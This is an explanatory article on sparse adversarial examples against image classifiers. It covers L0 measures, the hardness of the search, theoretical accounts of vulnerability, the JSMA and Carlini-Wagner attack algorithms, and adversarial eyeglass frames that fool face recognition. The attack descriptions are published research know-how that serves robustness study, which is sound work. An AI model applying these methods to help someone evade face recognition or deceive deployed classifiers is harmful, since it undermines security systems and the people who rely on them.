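# Sparse adversarial examples and the eyeglasses that fooled face recognition

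## What a sparse adversarial example is

A sparse adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered in a few places so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. The alteration may be only a handful of recoloured pixels in a photograph, though each of those pixels can change a great deal, from black to white for instance. The best-known related physical attack uses eyeglasses. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) described printed frames that leave most of the image unchanged but made face-recognition networks misidentify the people wearing them.

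### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Research in this field often uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image is 32×32 pixels, for a total of 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly resize its images to 224×224, or 50,176 pixels.

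A neural network uses these values to compute one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. The conversion keeps the order of the classes, so an attacker can work with the raw scores directly. The margin matters most. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If "cat" is correct and scores 7.1 while "dog" comes next at 5.3, the margin is 1.8, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

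The gradient of the margin with respect to the image is a second list of numbers, one for each colour value. Each entry gives the rate at which the margin rises or falls when that value increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass. The gradient therefore shows which way to change each of the 3,072 values, but only for small changes, because it describes the network's behaviour close to the current image.

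Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. The image classifier AlexNet had labelled their photographs correctly, but it labelled them "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person can hardly see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that one gradient computation can be enough. They changed the label that another network, GoogLeNet, gave an image by shifting every value in the image by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

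Both of these are dense attacks, which may change every input by a small amount. Sparse attacks change only a few inputs but may change them by a large amount, and the result usually looks different. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows an image in which only 0.04% of the pixels differ from the original, yet the changes are easy to see because the altered pixels' colours clash with their surroundings. Such an image still counts as adversarial because a viewer can easily name the object in it. Croce and Hein compare such changes to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield.

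### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, $\delta = x' - x$. Its support is the set of inputs at which that difference is not zero. To compare perturbations one needs a measure of size, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

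With $p = 1$ this is the L1 size, the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. With $p = 2$ it is the L2 size, the straight-line distance between the two images. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the L-infinity size, which is the largest single change. The L0 count is the number of inputs changed, whatever the size of each change. Most papers call it the L0 norm, although mathematically it is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation would double a norm but doesn't change this count.

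Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show how much these measures can differ. One shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count, in pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| L0 count, in colour values | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 size | 96.4 | 3 |
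| L2 size | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity size | 0.031 | 1 |

The L2 distance from the original image is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$ for the faint change spread over the whole picture and $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}$ for the altered pixel, and the two are almost equal. By the L-infinity measure, the altered pixel is about 32 times farther from the original. A sparse change can therefore be large even though it affects few pixels. Carlini and Wagner treat such norms as reasonable approximations of the distance a person perceives between two images, but they add that none is perfect and leave constructing a better measure to future work.

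An L1 limit does not enforce sparsity, though it looks like a compromise because every change counts toward the total, which discourages spreading. An L1 size of 3 allows either one pixel to turn from black to white or each of the 3,072 values to shift by about 0.001, a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, give this as a reason for studying the L0 count directly. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) likewise finds that an L1 limit caps the total change an adversary may make but does not determine where successful attacks make it.

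The L0 count treats a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 1. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore uses a looser definition, under which a perturbation is sparse if only a few pixels change significantly, and ignores tiny changes elsewhere. Most work on sparse attacks keeps to the strict count. An attacker who changes a pixel then has no reason to change it only slightly, so the altered pixels tend to end up at extreme colours.

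### Counting pixels and counting colour values

"How many inputs changed" has two answers for a colour image. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, and see little meaning in a measure that lets an attacker alter one colour plane but not another. Croce and Hein write the same rule as a formula, in which $i$ runs over pixels and $j$ over the three colours:

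$$\sum_{i} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}[x'_{ij} \neq x_{ij}]$$

The inner term is 1 if colour $j$ of pixel $i$ has changed and 0 if not, and taking the maximum ensures that a pixel counts once however many of its colours change. Other researchers count each colour value separately. *$\sigma$-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) does this, treating a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 inputs that an attacker can change independently.

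Whether a budget counts pixels or colour values affects results a good deal, so a claim that some number of changes fools a network means little unless we know which was counted. A pixel budget $k$ is the largest number of pixels an attack may change, and it covers up to $3k$ colour values. A budget of $k$ colour values touches at most $k$ pixels, so the pixel budget permits everything it permits. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call the two settings "not directly comparable" and run the same attack under both. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks, a budget of 24 pixels left the network wrong on 81.0% of the test images, compared with 38.3% for a budget of 24 colour values. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a budget of 50, the gap was narrower, 95.8% against 88.8%, but both figures were already close to 100%.

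### The two forms of the problem

An attacker can ask for the smallest support that works. Cinà and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem, with $f(x)$ for the label that the network assigns, $y$ for the correct label and $d$ for the number of input values:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. If the network already gets the original wrong, the answer is a perturbation of zero.

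Alternatively, the attacker accepts a budget and tries to succeed within it. Writing $m$ for the margin, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta} m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \leq k, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

and the search can stop as soon as the margin falls below zero. Some attacks use another measure of the network's error in place of the margin, but the constraint is the same.

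An exact solution to the smallest-support problem would determine whether an attack exists at every budget. If seven pixels are the fewest that fool the network on some image, an attack exists for every budget of seven or more and for none below. In practice, algorithms find a small support but cannot prove it is the smallest, so its size is an upper limit on the true minimum. A fixed-budget attack covers only one value of $k$, so Cinà and colleagues had to rerun such attacks at budgets of 24, 50 and 100 to compare them with their own. However, a fixed-budget attack does not need to minimise the number of changed pixels within its budget. Croce and colleagues use the whole budget from the first step because they expect a larger perturbation to cause an error sooner.

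### Why the search is hard

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets are convex, so the average of two perturbations within one of these budgets is also within it. This fails for the L0 budget. If an attacker may change only one pixel, turning pixel A white is allowed, and so is turning pixel B white, but the average of the two turns both pixels grey and breaks the limit.

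Projected gradient descent, the standard method for dense attacks, relies on moving smoothly through the allowed set. It takes a step along the gradient, returns to the nearest point within the budget, and repeats. With a pixel budget, the return step discards all but $k$ of the changes the gradient step just made. Zhong and colleagues report that adapting the method directly to the L0 count is very likely to leave it stuck in a poor solution.

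The count of changed pixels has no useful slope to follow either. Shrinking the change at one pixel from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't affect the count, which drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. The margin still has a gradient, but it describes the effect of small steps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) points out that a single permitted pixel change is not a small step. When a pixel jumps from black to white, the network's response can differ widely from what the gradient at black predicts.

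Trying every possibility is impractical. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 1,024, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than ten million years. If each pixel may take only the eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off, every choice of 10 pixels also has about a billion colour combinations. For 50 pixels in an ImageNet image, the number of supports is around $10^{170}$, before counting colours. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest support is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the inputs grow. These difficulties apply to finding the smallest support with certainty, but an attacker needs only one support that works, and a vulnerable network may have a great many.

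### Supports that the attacker chooses and supports fixed in advance

Croce and colleagues describe any sparse attack by two unknowns, the positions to change and the values to put there. In the scattered-pixel attacks discussed so far, the attacker chooses both. In other cases, the attacker has no control over the positions and chooses only the values. Croce and colleagues test one such case, a border two pixels wide around a 224×224 image, which covers 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the picture.

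Eyeglass frames also have a fixed support. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) states that the perturbation can enter the image only within the area of the frames. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), gives that area as about 6.5% of a 224×224 face image, which is about 3,260 pixels. Adversarial patches fall in between, since an attacker may be able to move a patch of a given shape around the image. A 20×20 pixel square fits into a 224×224 image in 42,025 positions, few enough to test one by one.

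Fixing the support removes the combinatorial half of the problem, which is choosing the pixels to change. Averaging two colourings of the same frame gives a third colouring of that frame, so the set of allowed perturbations is convex again and ordinary gradient methods apply. However, the attacker can no longer choose the most sensitive pixels. A free choice of pixels is never worse than a fixed area of the same size, because that area is one of the options. A count of 3,260 pixels in a frame is therefore not directly comparable to a count of 50 scattered pixels, even though both are L0 counts, because the attacker was free to choose the pixels only in the second case.

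### What the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and how to keep score

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be the scores of all classes or just the winning label. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines the terms slightly differently. In its definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a range of "gray-box" cases lies in between. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real attacker, but the main reason to study it, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. Withholding access also gives less protection than it seems to. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool another trained on different data,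 so an attacker can develop them on a substitute network.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In face recognition, these are called dodging (being recognised as anyone but oneself) and impersonation (being recognised as a specific other person). A targeted attack is at least as hard, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. How much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

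The usual score for a model under attack is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Suppose a network classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack that may change up to 10 pixels per image makes it misclassify 880 of those. Robust accuracy is then 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Some papers instead report robust error, here 94%, and others report the attack's success rate among the images the model originally classified correctly, here 880 out of 940, or 93.6%.

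Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it as well as on the model. Carlini and Wagner distinguish proofs, which give a lower bound on a network's robustness, from attacks, which give an upper bound. The 6% in the example means that at most 6% of the images withstand every possible change of 10 pixels. A better search could lower that figure without any change to the network.

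## Why changing a few inputs can be enough

A small linear model shows when a few large changes do more damage than many small ones. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs plus a constant. In case A, ten inputs have a weight of 0.5 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.01. In case B, every input has a weight of 0.0149. The weights add up to 14.9 in both cases.

An attacker who shifts every input by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 0.03 × 14.9 = 0.447 in either case. If the attacker can instead change only ten inputs, but by 0.5 each, the best choice is the ten with the largest weights. This lowers the margin by 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in case A, but only by 10 × 0.5 × 0.0149, or about 0.07, in case B. If the margin starts at 0.9, making it negative with changes of 0.5 requires four inputs in case A and 121 in case B.

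For any weights $w_i$, the largest drop that each kind of attack can cause is

$$\text{dense: } \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{sparse: } r \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} |w_i|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change allowed at every input, $r$ is the change allowed at each of the $k$ chosen inputs, and "top $k$" means the $k$ largest weights. The dense drop depends only on the sum of the weights. The sparse drop also depends on how much of that sum sits in a few places, so a model's weakness to sparse attacks depends on how concentrated its sensitivity is.

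The participation ratio measures how concentrated the weights are. It is the square of the sum of their absolute values, divided by the sum of their squares, and can be read as the effective number of inputs that contribute. The ratio is about 85 in case A and exactly 1,000 in case B.

Close to a given image, a neural network behaves much like a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient, so the weights differ from image to image. (SparseFool, an attack covered in the next section, exploits the nearly flat decision boundaries that result.)

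### How concentrated the sensitivity of real networks is

Research on dense attacks tends to treat sparsity in a model as a benefit. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) argues that a classifier built on sparse features is harder to attack because sparsity shrinks the norms that govern the worst-case change. For a linear model under a dense attack, that norm is the sum of the weights in the formula above. A smaller sum doesn't necessarily help against a sparse attack, though. If case A lost its 990 small weights and kept the ten large ones, the sum would fall from 14.9 to 5 and the dense attack would lower the margin by 0.15, but the ten-input attack would still lower it by 2.5.

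Something like this may happen in adversarial training, when researchers train networks on attacked images to make them resist dense attacks. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) analyzed networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of the usual training method. They proved that as the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks, training against L-infinity attacks selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one with low complexity and a low average L1 size of its gradient. Penalties on L1 size are known to push many entries to zero or close to it.

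Much larger networks showed the same pattern. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the L1 size of the gradient and raised the share of entries near zero. Training against L2 attacks did not make the gradients sparser by the measure Lunk and colleagues used. They tested robustness with a dense attack, so their results do not show whether the more concentrated gradients make a sparse attack easier. That depends on whether the few largest entries shrink along with the rest.

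Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks need to concentrate their changes. They held the L1 budget fixed, capped the change at each colour value, and measured how much of an attack's success remained. In all 18 combinations of an ordinary network and an attack that they tried, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the success. On a CIFAR-10 network, one attack's perturbations had a participation ratio of about 37 colour values without the cap and about 90 with it, for the same total change. Ordinary networks can thus be fooled in many ways, few of which need large changes in a handful of places.

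For networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the results depended on the attack used. APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which fits the idea that the remaining weakness is more concentrated. But SLIDE kept all of its success on the ImageNet network with a cap of only 4/255, so part of the apparent concentration may come from how a particular attack searches.

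### A limit that holds for every classifier

Concentration is a property of one model. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples, and they proved a separate theorem for sparse ones.

In the theorem, an image with $n$ input values is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$. Each class $c$ has a probability density over this cube, and $U_c$ is the density's highest value. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, like random noise, $U_c$ would be 1, the lowest value possible. $U_c$ rises as the images cluster more tightly. The classifier must label every point in the cube, and the theorem applies to any class whose label covers at most half of it. At least one such class always exists.

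Draw an image at random from that class. With probability at least

$$1 - 2\,U_c\, e^{-k^2/n}$$

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or will get it wrong after someone changes at most $k$ of its input values. The changed values stay between 0 and 1.

The proof uses an inequality about high-dimensional cubes due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand. The points that the classifier labels as something other than $c$ fill at least half of the cube. The inequality implies that almost every point in the cube can be moved into that region by changing at most $k$ inputs, and the exceptions fill a volume of at most $2e^{-k^2/n}$. An image of class $c$ is safe only if it is one of these exceptions. Since the density never exceeds $U_c$, the chance of drawing a safe image is at most $U_c$ times their volume.

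With $U_c = 1$, the number of changes needed grows with the square root of $n$, so it becomes a smaller share of the image as $n$ increases. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, 96 changes (3.1%) guarantee that at least 90% of the class is vulnerable. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the same guarantee takes 672 changes (0.45%).

Real classes are far from evenly spread, however, and the guarantee weakens quickly as they tighten. Suppose each colour value of a class varies evenly and independently within a range narrower than the full 0 to 1. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, use such distributions as an illustration. For a range of width $a$, the peak density is $U_c = a^{-n}$, and the theorem gives these figures for CIFAR-10:

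| Width of the range for each colour value | Changes that guarantee 90% of the class is vulnerable (out of 3,072) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 323 |
| 0.9 | 1,002 |
| 0.5 | 2,560 |
| 0.35 | no guarantee at any number |

Photographs also cluster in another way, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues note that if the images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, $U_c$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. They fix this by first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume. This is reasonable for dense attacks, but it defeats the purpose of sparse ones, because the final image then differs from the original photograph at every pixel.

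#### Whether larger images are easier to attack

Shafahi and colleagues argue that high-resolution images are not inherently more vulnerable, even though the theorem might seem to imply it. Their thought experiment uses MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of inputs but leaves the digits the same. They prove that the best achievable robustness, measured by L2 distance, then doubles, as does the L2 size of the images. The peak density rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

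In their view, how easily a classifier can be fooled depends on how complex the images are. They compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest this is probably because photographs of animals and vehicles vary more than digits do, which keeps $U_c$ lower. They warn that for complex image classes, the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". They add that nobody can calculate the limit for a real dataset, because the exact distribution of real images can't be known. The experiments also measured the size of changes by L2 distance, not by the number of pixels changed.

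Pal and colleagues observed that people still recognise a photograph after someone recolours a few pixels. At least one robust classifier therefore exists, and the theorem's conclusion cannot hold for natural images when only a few pixels change. Using the same inequality, they proved that a classifier can withstand $k$ changes on nearly all images only if most images in at least one class lie in a region of volume at most $C e^{-k^2/n}$, where $C$ is at most 2 if the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube. Conversely, a robust classifier must exist if each class is concentrated in its own region and the regions are far enough apart.

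The condition is easy to meet for the number of changes attackers make. For 50 changed values in a CIFAR-10 image, it requires only that the region fill no more than about 89% of the cube, and photographs of horses surely fill far less, so the theorem gives no reason to think that sparse robustness is impossible for photographs. It also can't explain why networks fail where people succeed, because it applies equally to both.

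### Networks that divide the input space with hyperplanes

An explanation of real failures has to use something specific to neural networks. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, used the fact that common networks are piecewise linear. (Hamming distance is another name for the L0 count.) They objected that concentration arguments like the one above explain only untargeted attacks. Such arguments also fail if natural images lie far from the boundary of the region that the network assigns to their class.

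The simplest case uses hyperplanes instead of a neural network. Each hyperplane is the set of points where some linear expression in the inputs equals zero. Twenty of them can divide the input space into as many as $2^{20}$ cells, about a million, each with its own pattern of plus and minus signs. Changing a single input changes all 20 expressions at once, in fixed proportions. To get from one cell to another, an attacker needs a combination of changes to a few inputs that pushes every expression towards its sign in the target cell, and the changes must be large enough for all the signs to match.

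With random hyperplanes, such combinations are surprisingly common. For $h$ hyperplanes, Shamir and colleagues estimate that $k$ changes should be enough once the number of inputs exceeds

$$\frac{2^{h/k}}{h^{(k-1)/k}}$$

With $h = 20$, changing one input is enough when there are about a million inputs, and changing two is enough when there are about 230. This is an estimate, not a proof, because it treats different combinations of inputs as independent. In a test with 250 inputs, pairs of inputs could produce about 35% of the sign patterns, and the share rose quickly with more inputs.

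The argument for networks uses the ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its slopes change only at the borders between them. For a network with ten classes, the attack works as follows:

1. Take the image to be attacked and any image from the target class. Move along the straight line between them and record how the ten scores change. This gives a path from the first image's scores to the second's.
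2. Go back to the first image and freeze all of its inputs except ten.
3. Within the current region, a 10×10 matrix links the ten free inputs to the ten scores. Inverting the matrix shows how to move the inputs so that the scores follow the recorded path.
4. At the border of the region, recalculate the matrix and carry on until the scores match those of the second image.

The attack may take thousands of steps, but it changes the same ten inputs every time, so the L0 count never exceeds ten. The L2 distance can still grow large, because many small steps can add up. In practice the path can get stuck at a border where the required direction reverses, and letting the attack change one more input allows it to get around the border. The predicted count is therefore the number of classes plus one.

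Shamir and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. By changing only the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images, they made the network's scores for a "7" match its scores for each of the other digits. Many individual runs failed to converge, and the attack never succeeded with ten pixels.

The analysis predicts that the count does not depend on the size of the image or the depth of the network, and that adversarial training makes no difference to whether such examples exist. Its weakness is that it lets input values range from minus to plus infinity. In case B of the linear example, where each weight is 0.0149, a single input could wipe out a margin of 0.9 if it could move by about 60, but a pixel can move by at most 1. Without a limit on the size of each change, concentration no longer matters and changing almost any single input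 is enough. Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis does not directly apply to images because pixel values are bounded, and they leave the bounded case as an open problem.

When pixel values must stay valid, the number of changes an attack needs does not follow the number of classes. In the tests by Croce and colleagues described in the previous section, a specially trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 61.7% of images correctly when the attack could change 24 colour values, more than twice the predicted 11. A stronger search might have done better, but the gap is wide. For ImageNet the predicted count is 1,001, yet changing 50 colour values was enough to fool an ordinary network on most images. The ImageNet result is consistent with the theory, which gives a number of changes sufficient to set all the scores at once. An untargeted attack only has to raise one wrong class above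 the right one. The theory explains why changing a small set of inputs can be enough in principle, but it is little help in predicting how many pixels a real attack will need.

### The dimpled manifold account

Adi Shamir later proposed a different geometric explanation with new co-authors. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The network is trained only on points of this surface, so training does not constrain the decision boundary elsewhere.

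They propose that training has two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the image surface. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly to one side of the surface at images of cats and to the other at images of guacamole, so that each training image is on the correct side of the boundary. The dimples stay shallow because the network develops steep gradients at right angles to the surface. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary and produce an adversarial example. The step looks like noise because it does not move the image towards any real picture of guacamole.

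When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary dropped sharply in the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and split adversarial perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was nearly enough to change the label by itself. The part along the surface barely affected the scores, although only that part made visual sense. In an attack that turned an "8" into a "2", its changes went toward opening the loops of the 8.

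Proponents of this account acknowledge that it covers only two-class problems and L2 distance, and that it does not explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. A rival account holds that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people never notice. Both accounts can explain an experiment in which a network trained only on adversarial images with visibly wrong labels still classified many ordinary images correctly. Shamir and colleagues call the two views complementary. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange in the online journal Distill, proponents of the patterns account accept that high dimension and other causes can also produce adversarial examples.

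A more direct challenge comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Shamir and colleagues say adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the rest of the boundary much as it was, but this paper found larger changes. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to estimate how many dimensions the region for that class extends into, again with a participation ratio. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072, compared with about 10 for actual photographs of one class. For the most robust networks, it was about 250. Training that only deepened dimples near the photographs should not shrink whole regions this much.

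Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class region spreads through so much of the image space that every image lies close to all of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but adversarial training could be causing both the lower dimension and the robustness. A region can also have full dimension while filling almost none of the space, as a tiny ball does. In their simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid, a random point is still about 7 units from a region of full dimension, whereas the dense CIFAR-10 perturbation in the previous section's table had an L2 size of only 1.74. In their measurements on real networks, the distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose, which supports their explanation better than the model does.

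Both accounts use L2 distance rather than pixel counts, but a short L2 distance to the boundary can be enough for a sparse attack. Suppose the boundary lies 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 image and the shortest way there spreads evenly over all 3,072 colour values, as in case B of the linear example. A dense attack has to change each value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 256-level scale. Changing one value by its full range moves the image $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018, towards the boundary, so a sparse attack needs only 12 values, which can fit into four pixels. If each value can move by only half its range, the attack needs 23 values, or eight pixels. If the boundary were ten times farther away, the full-range attack would need 111 values, or 37 pixels.

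By this estimate, changing a few pixels can fool a network even if its sensitivity is spread evenly across the pixels, provided that the decision boundary is close enough to the image. If the sensitivity is concentrated in certain pixels, even fewer changes are needed. The estimate assumes that the boundary stays flat as a pixel changes from one extreme value to the other.

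## Choosing which inputs to change with gradients

In a linear model, an attacker can change the inputs with the largest weights. The gradient plays the role of the weights in a neural network, but it changes whenever a pixel changes, so the best second pixel depends on the first. The earliest gradient-based sparse attack recomputed the gradient after changing each pair of pixels. Later attacks started with a dense perturbation and reduced the number of inputs it changed, or replaced the count of changed inputs with a quantity that has a usable gradient.

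### Adding pixels in pairs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is a targeted attack. A network's Jacobian is the table of slopes of all its class scores, with one entry for each class and each input. For a target class $t$, JSMA reduces this table to two numbers per input:

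$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $Z_j$ is the score of class $j$. Brightening pixel $i$ slightly changes the target's score at the rate $a_i$ and the combined score of all the other classes at the rate $b_i$. The saliency map turns the two rates into one number:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

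A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so they added the rates of two pixels and scored the pair. One pixel can then make up for a small flaw in the other. In their example, pixel A has rates of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and pixel B has rates of −0.5 and −6. Suppose the image has only two more pixels, C with rates of 2 and −1.5, and D with rates of 1 and 2.

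| Pixels brightened | Target's rate ($a$) | Other classes' rate ($b$) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1.5 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| A and C | 7 | −1.4 | 9.8 |
| A and D | 6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.5 | −7.5 | 11.25 |
| B and D | 0.5 | −4 | 2 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only pixel C is worth changing on its own, but A and B as a pair score far higher than any other pair, even though each fails the test alone. JSMA sets both to full brightness, removes them from the list of candidates, recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and scores the remaining pairs. It repeats this, without undoing earlier changes, until the network outputs the target class or the pixel budget runs out.

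Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a small MNIST network. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the other nine digits, changing at most 112 of its 784 pixels. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 32 pixels on average. A version that darkened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The researchers also showed altered digits to people recruited online. When no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, people named the digit correctly 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images.

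JSMA can score every pair in an MNIST image, which has about 307,000 of them, but this is impractical for larger images. An ImageNet picture at 299×299 has 268,203 colour values and about 36 billion pairs, which JSMA would have to score again at every step. Carlini and Wagner reported that JSMA could not run on ImageNet for this reason, and that its success rate fell sharply if they dropped the pairs. They also criticised the score because the sum $b_i$ gives every other class the same weight. JSMA therefore rejects a pixel that would raise the target's score by 10 if it would also raise the least likely class's score by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted.

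### Removing pixels from a dense perturbation

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner approached the problem from the other end. Their L0 attack begins with every pixel available and rules pixels out until the attack no longer works. Each round runs a dense attack on the pixels still available, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

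The function $f$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest class score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to $f$ relative to keeping the perturbation small. The attack starts with $c$ at about 0.0001 and doubles it until the perturbation succeeds.

The attack then estimates how much each pixel contributed to the reduction in $f$ by taking the gradient of $f$ at the altered image and multiplying each entry by the change at that pixel. It restores the original value of the pixel that contributed least, keeps that pixel fixed from then on, and starts the next round from the previous solution to save time. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead left about 1.5 times as many pixels altered, because a small change at a very sensitive pixel can matter more than a big change elsewhere.

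On MNIST, with a randomly chosen target, the attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 or 56 for JSMA, depending on the version. (Papernot's average of 32 came from a different network and left out attempts that exceeded the pixel limit.) The attack was also the first published one to produce targeted sparse examples on ImageNet. Against the Inception v3 network, it changed 48 pixels on average to get any wrong label, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. All of these attempts succeeded, but a different set of pixels might have been smaller, because the attack stops when it cannot remove any more pixels from the set it is changing.

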